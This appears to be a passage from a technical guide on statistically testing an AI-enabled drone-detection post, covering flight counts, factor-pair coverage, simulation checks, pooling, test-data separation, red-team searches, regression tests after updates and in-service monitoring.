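The amount of testing for false reports is measured in hours of watching rather than number of flights. If false reports arrive at a constant average rate and none occur in three days of watching, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than one a day. To show this separately for fog, they need three days of watching in fog without a false report.

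### Reducing the number of flights

At ten minutes each, 2,124 flights take 354 hours, or about 44 eight-hour days, plus the wait for suitable weather. Testers can reduce the number of flights in several ways, but each requires them to assume something the omitted flights would have tested.

| Plan | Flights | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fly every combination | 2,124 | Flights are independent |
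| Cover every pair of factors | 708 | No failure needs a particular combination of all three factors |
| Insert faults into recorded flights | 177 | Inserted faults act like real ones |
| Pool all conditions | 59 | The success rate is the same everywhere |

#### Covering pairs of factors

Twelve combinations are enough to cover every pairing of weather with sensor state, weather with deception, and sensor state with deception. Each cell in this table gives the deception to use.

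| Sensor state | Clear air | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | None | Radio | Radio and radar |
| Radar jammed | Radio | Radio and radar | None |
| Camera lens dirty | Radio and radar | None | Radio |
| Radio detector dead | None | Radio | Radio and radar |

At 59 flights each, these 12 combinations take 708 flights. The other 24 are not tested directly, and one of them looks dangerous. In fog with the radar jammed, only the radio detector is still useful, so a false radio signal could mislead the post completely. The plan tests fog with a jammed radar only without deception, and it tests the false radio signal only where the radar or the camera can still expose it. An engineer who knows how the sensors work would add a test of all three conditions together, bringing the total to 767 flights.

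It also makes sense to start with the conditions that seem hardest. If the post succeeds on only 80% of flights in one of them, the first failure comes after five flights on average, and the developers can begin repairs before the team spends weeks flying in clear air.

#### Simulation and recorded flights

Browne and Bailey (2025) warn in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a single field demonstration can miss an AI system's weak points, and that testing such a system may take thousands of simulated sorties. A simulator can run all 36 combinations overnight. More runs reduce random error but don't correct errors in the simulator, such as fog that is too thin, so testers have to compare some of its predictions with real flights.

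This comparison is less precise than it may seem. If the true success rate is 95%, the result of 59 flights has a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 59) = 2.8 points

Flights and simulation could therefore agree even if the simulator were five points too optimistic. Agreement in clear air is also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in fog. Testers need to check the simulator against flights in each kind of weather, and preferably in the hardest combinations.

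A middle way is to record the raw sensor data from real flights and insert the faults afterwards, for example by blurring the infrared images or deleting the radio data. Fifty-nine flights in each of the three types of weather, 177 in all, can then cover all 36 combinations. But if the 59 flights in fog happened to be easy ones, all 12 fog results will be too good. Some flights with real faults are still necessary, because real faults can also affect the post in ways that altered recordings don't reproduce, such as when a jammer overloads the radar receiver.

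#### Pooling across conditions

Pooling is the cheapest method and the riskiest. Suppose the post always fails in one of the 36 conditions and never fails in the others. If the conditions are equally common, its average success rate is 35/36, or 97.2%, which is above the minimum. It has a 19% chance of getting through 59 randomly chosen flights without a failure. The test could therefore pass a post that meets the minimum on average but always fails in the condition an enemy would choose.

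Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each condition's result towards the overall average, with the largest shifts for conditions with few flights. This reduces random error when the conditions are similar, but it can also make a weak condition look better than it is. If a condition has 14 successes in 20 flights, the overall average is 96%, and the model gives the two equal weight, the estimate is 83% instead of 70%. Testers should therefore report the unpooled figures alongside the pooled ones.

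### Keeping the test data unseen

The calculation for 59 flights assumes that developers did not choose the post's software because it did well on those flights. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 59 recordings, and each version has a true success rate of 95% and makes errors independently of the others. A given version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is 63%. The developers could submit that version in good faith even though it is no better than the others.

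SAIL-ON avoided this problem by separating those who wrote the tests from those who built the programs. Holder, Langley and colleagues think it is essential to keep the tests secret, but note that this makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. One remedy is to publish each test set after retiring it.

Testers also have to divide the data by flight, not by image. One flight may produce hundreds of nearly identical infrared images. If half go into training and half into the test, the software can succeed by recognising a flight it was trained on. Dividing by day, site or type of drone is stricter. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides on lessons from Pentagon programmes, advises testers to save data for later because they will "almost certainly get it wrong the first time".

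### Why an opponent's search gives no failure probability

Testers fix the deception in the 36 combinations in advance, so they can use 59 flights to measure how often it works. A red team instead looks for any deception that works. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts, the post's failure rate under attack is not 0.5%, because a real enemy who found the same trick would use it every time.

Two hundred failed attempts to fool the post also don't show that it is safe. Suppose one combination of signal strength, timing and direction out of 10,000 fools it. Testers who try 299 different combinations at random have a 3% chance of finding that one, and would probably report a success rate of at least 99%. An enemy who understands the fusion software might find it in an afternoon.

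A report of such a search should give the team's size, time, equipment and knowledge of the post, and the worst result the team achieved. "Four people with full access to the software found no working deception in 40 hours" is a weaker claim than a probability, but a commander can compare it with the effort an enemy is likely to make.

### What to repeat after an update

Retraining can make a system worse at tasks it already did well, so an update needs regression tests. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Pentagon checklist, asks whether testers have covered every component, both alone and within the whole system. How many of these tests they need to repeat depends on what has changed.

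| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New alarm threshold | Detection time and false alarms of change, using recordings |
| Retrained infrared model | All 36 combinations on recordings, calibration, processing speed on the post's own computer, and flights in the new condition and the worst old one |
| New radar or camera | Flights in all three weathers, and checks of alignment and timing between sensors |
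| New clock or tracking software | A continuous run longer than any planned deployment, with flights at the end |

The last row covers faults that appear only after hours of running, like the Patriot clock error at Dhahran. Automatic reweighting of the post's sensors needs no new approval if it also happened during the original tests, but a retrained model does need new approval.

Both versions should process the same recordings so testers can compare them flight by flight. Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 flights and the new one on 960, with the new version correcting 35 errors and introducing 25. With 60 changed results, a difference of about eight could easily arise by chance, so a net gain of ten is weak evidence of improvement. But if 20 of the 25 new errors come from flights in fog with the radar jammed, the update has probably made the post perform worse in those conditions.

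The measure for each condition is

loss on old conditions = approved version's score − new version's score

A programme might limit the loss in any condition to two points. That limit fails if testers compare each version only with the previous one, because ten updates that each lose one point would all pass but lose ten points in total. Testers should also compare each new version with the first approved one. L2M made both comparisons, using backward transfer for the latest step and performance maintenance for the longer period.

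The permanent set of tests should include conditions that have caused failures in service. Each update should also be tested on some flights that the developers have never seen.

### What monitoring in use can add

Monitoring can show which conditions are common, how often the sensors disagree, and when the share of "unknown" labels rises. It cannot directly count the drones that no sensor registered. Operators' corrections also tend to leave out missed drones, because operators mostly check objects that the post has already reported.

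The crew can fill part of this gap by flying its own drone past the post without warning the operators. Suppose it makes ten such flights a week and investigates if two or more fail. If the true success rate is 99%, this rule causes a needless investigation about once in four and a half years. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the rule has a 62% chance of detecting the problem in any given week. The drone must sometimes fly without radio signals, or the check will miss a weakness that an enemy might exploit.

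*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, calls for revalidation at regular intervals or after particular events. Richard and colleagues add that evidence should expire under defined conditions and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The post's approval could lapse after six months, after two failed flights in a week, when a new type of drone appears, or when more than 5% of labels are "unknown". Until the testers have repeated the relevant flights, the crew could keep using the post as a warning aid but confirm each drone by another means before anyone fires.
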